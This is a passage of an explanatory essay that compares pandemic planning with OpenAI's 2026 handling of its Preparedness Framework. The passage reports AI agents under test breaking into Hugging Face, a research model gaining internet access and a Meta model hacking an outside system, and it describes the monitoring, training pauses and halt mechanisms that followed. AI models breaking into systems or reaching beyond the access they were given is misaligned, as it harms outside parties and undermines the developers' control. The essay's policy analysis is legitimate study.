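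The concentration of AI in a few companies could also make a response easier. High-trust countries may have done better in 2020 because millions of people changed their behaviour. Shutting down a dangerous AI model might require only a few firms to cooperate, if nobody else had a copy. The findings on public trust and state capacity may therefore apply less well to AI.

Finally, AI might help officials plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to improve forecasts and policy advice, but they observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models. They recommend changing the rules and training staff beforehand. This would be useful in many kinds of emergency, but least useful in one that gave officials reason to distrust the AI systems advising them.

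### OpenAI's framework in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already had a written plan, its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. The months since have been an early test of how well such a plan works in practice.

OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model involved in the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's use of this safeguard thus depended on a forecast of the model's abilities, which was wrong. British planners had made a similar mistake when they reserved contact tracing for outbreaks they expected to stay small.

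The framework worked better for Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI says was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level, on 1 September. The company had acted 25 days before it was sure, which few governments did in early 2020.

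By 18 August, OpenAI had paused for about two weeks the training that prepares models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical threshold, and that it had never before paused development over safety. The written commitment probably made the pause easier, but its effect is hard to separate from the pressure after the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined their urgency.

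OpenAI also went beyond the existing document by making monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring required about 20% more computing. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools. It thus turned a measure that depended on judging each model correctly into a more general one, the kind that carried over best in the pandemic.

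OpenAI decided to replace the whole framework while it was applying one part of it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covers the 18 August announcement. The company said that the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then most of the text was 32 months old. The British influenza strategy was nine years old when COVID-19 arrived. This difference fits the idea that detailed plans go out of date sooner when change is faster.

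The replacement has come in stages. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, could continue. The company described its guidelines as early and subject to change, and was still working on a framework to codify them. It was in the middle of another pause at the time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The first round of changes had evidently not been enough. One newer safeguard lets the company stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is fast enough even for a crisis that develops in hours.

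OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong much sooner than the British government did after Exercise Alice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on 26 August and linked to an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator.

This is still weak evidence that written frameworks are reliable. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether Astra had met the threshold, chose how to respond and is now revising the text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded its group of experienced planners in the same month as the break-in.

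Other companies also had incidents that summer. Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its access wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news report on the US congressman's website. The same report describes American lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If the incidents had opened a policy window, Congress did not yet have a bill before it, whereas British officials had a draft ready in March 2020.
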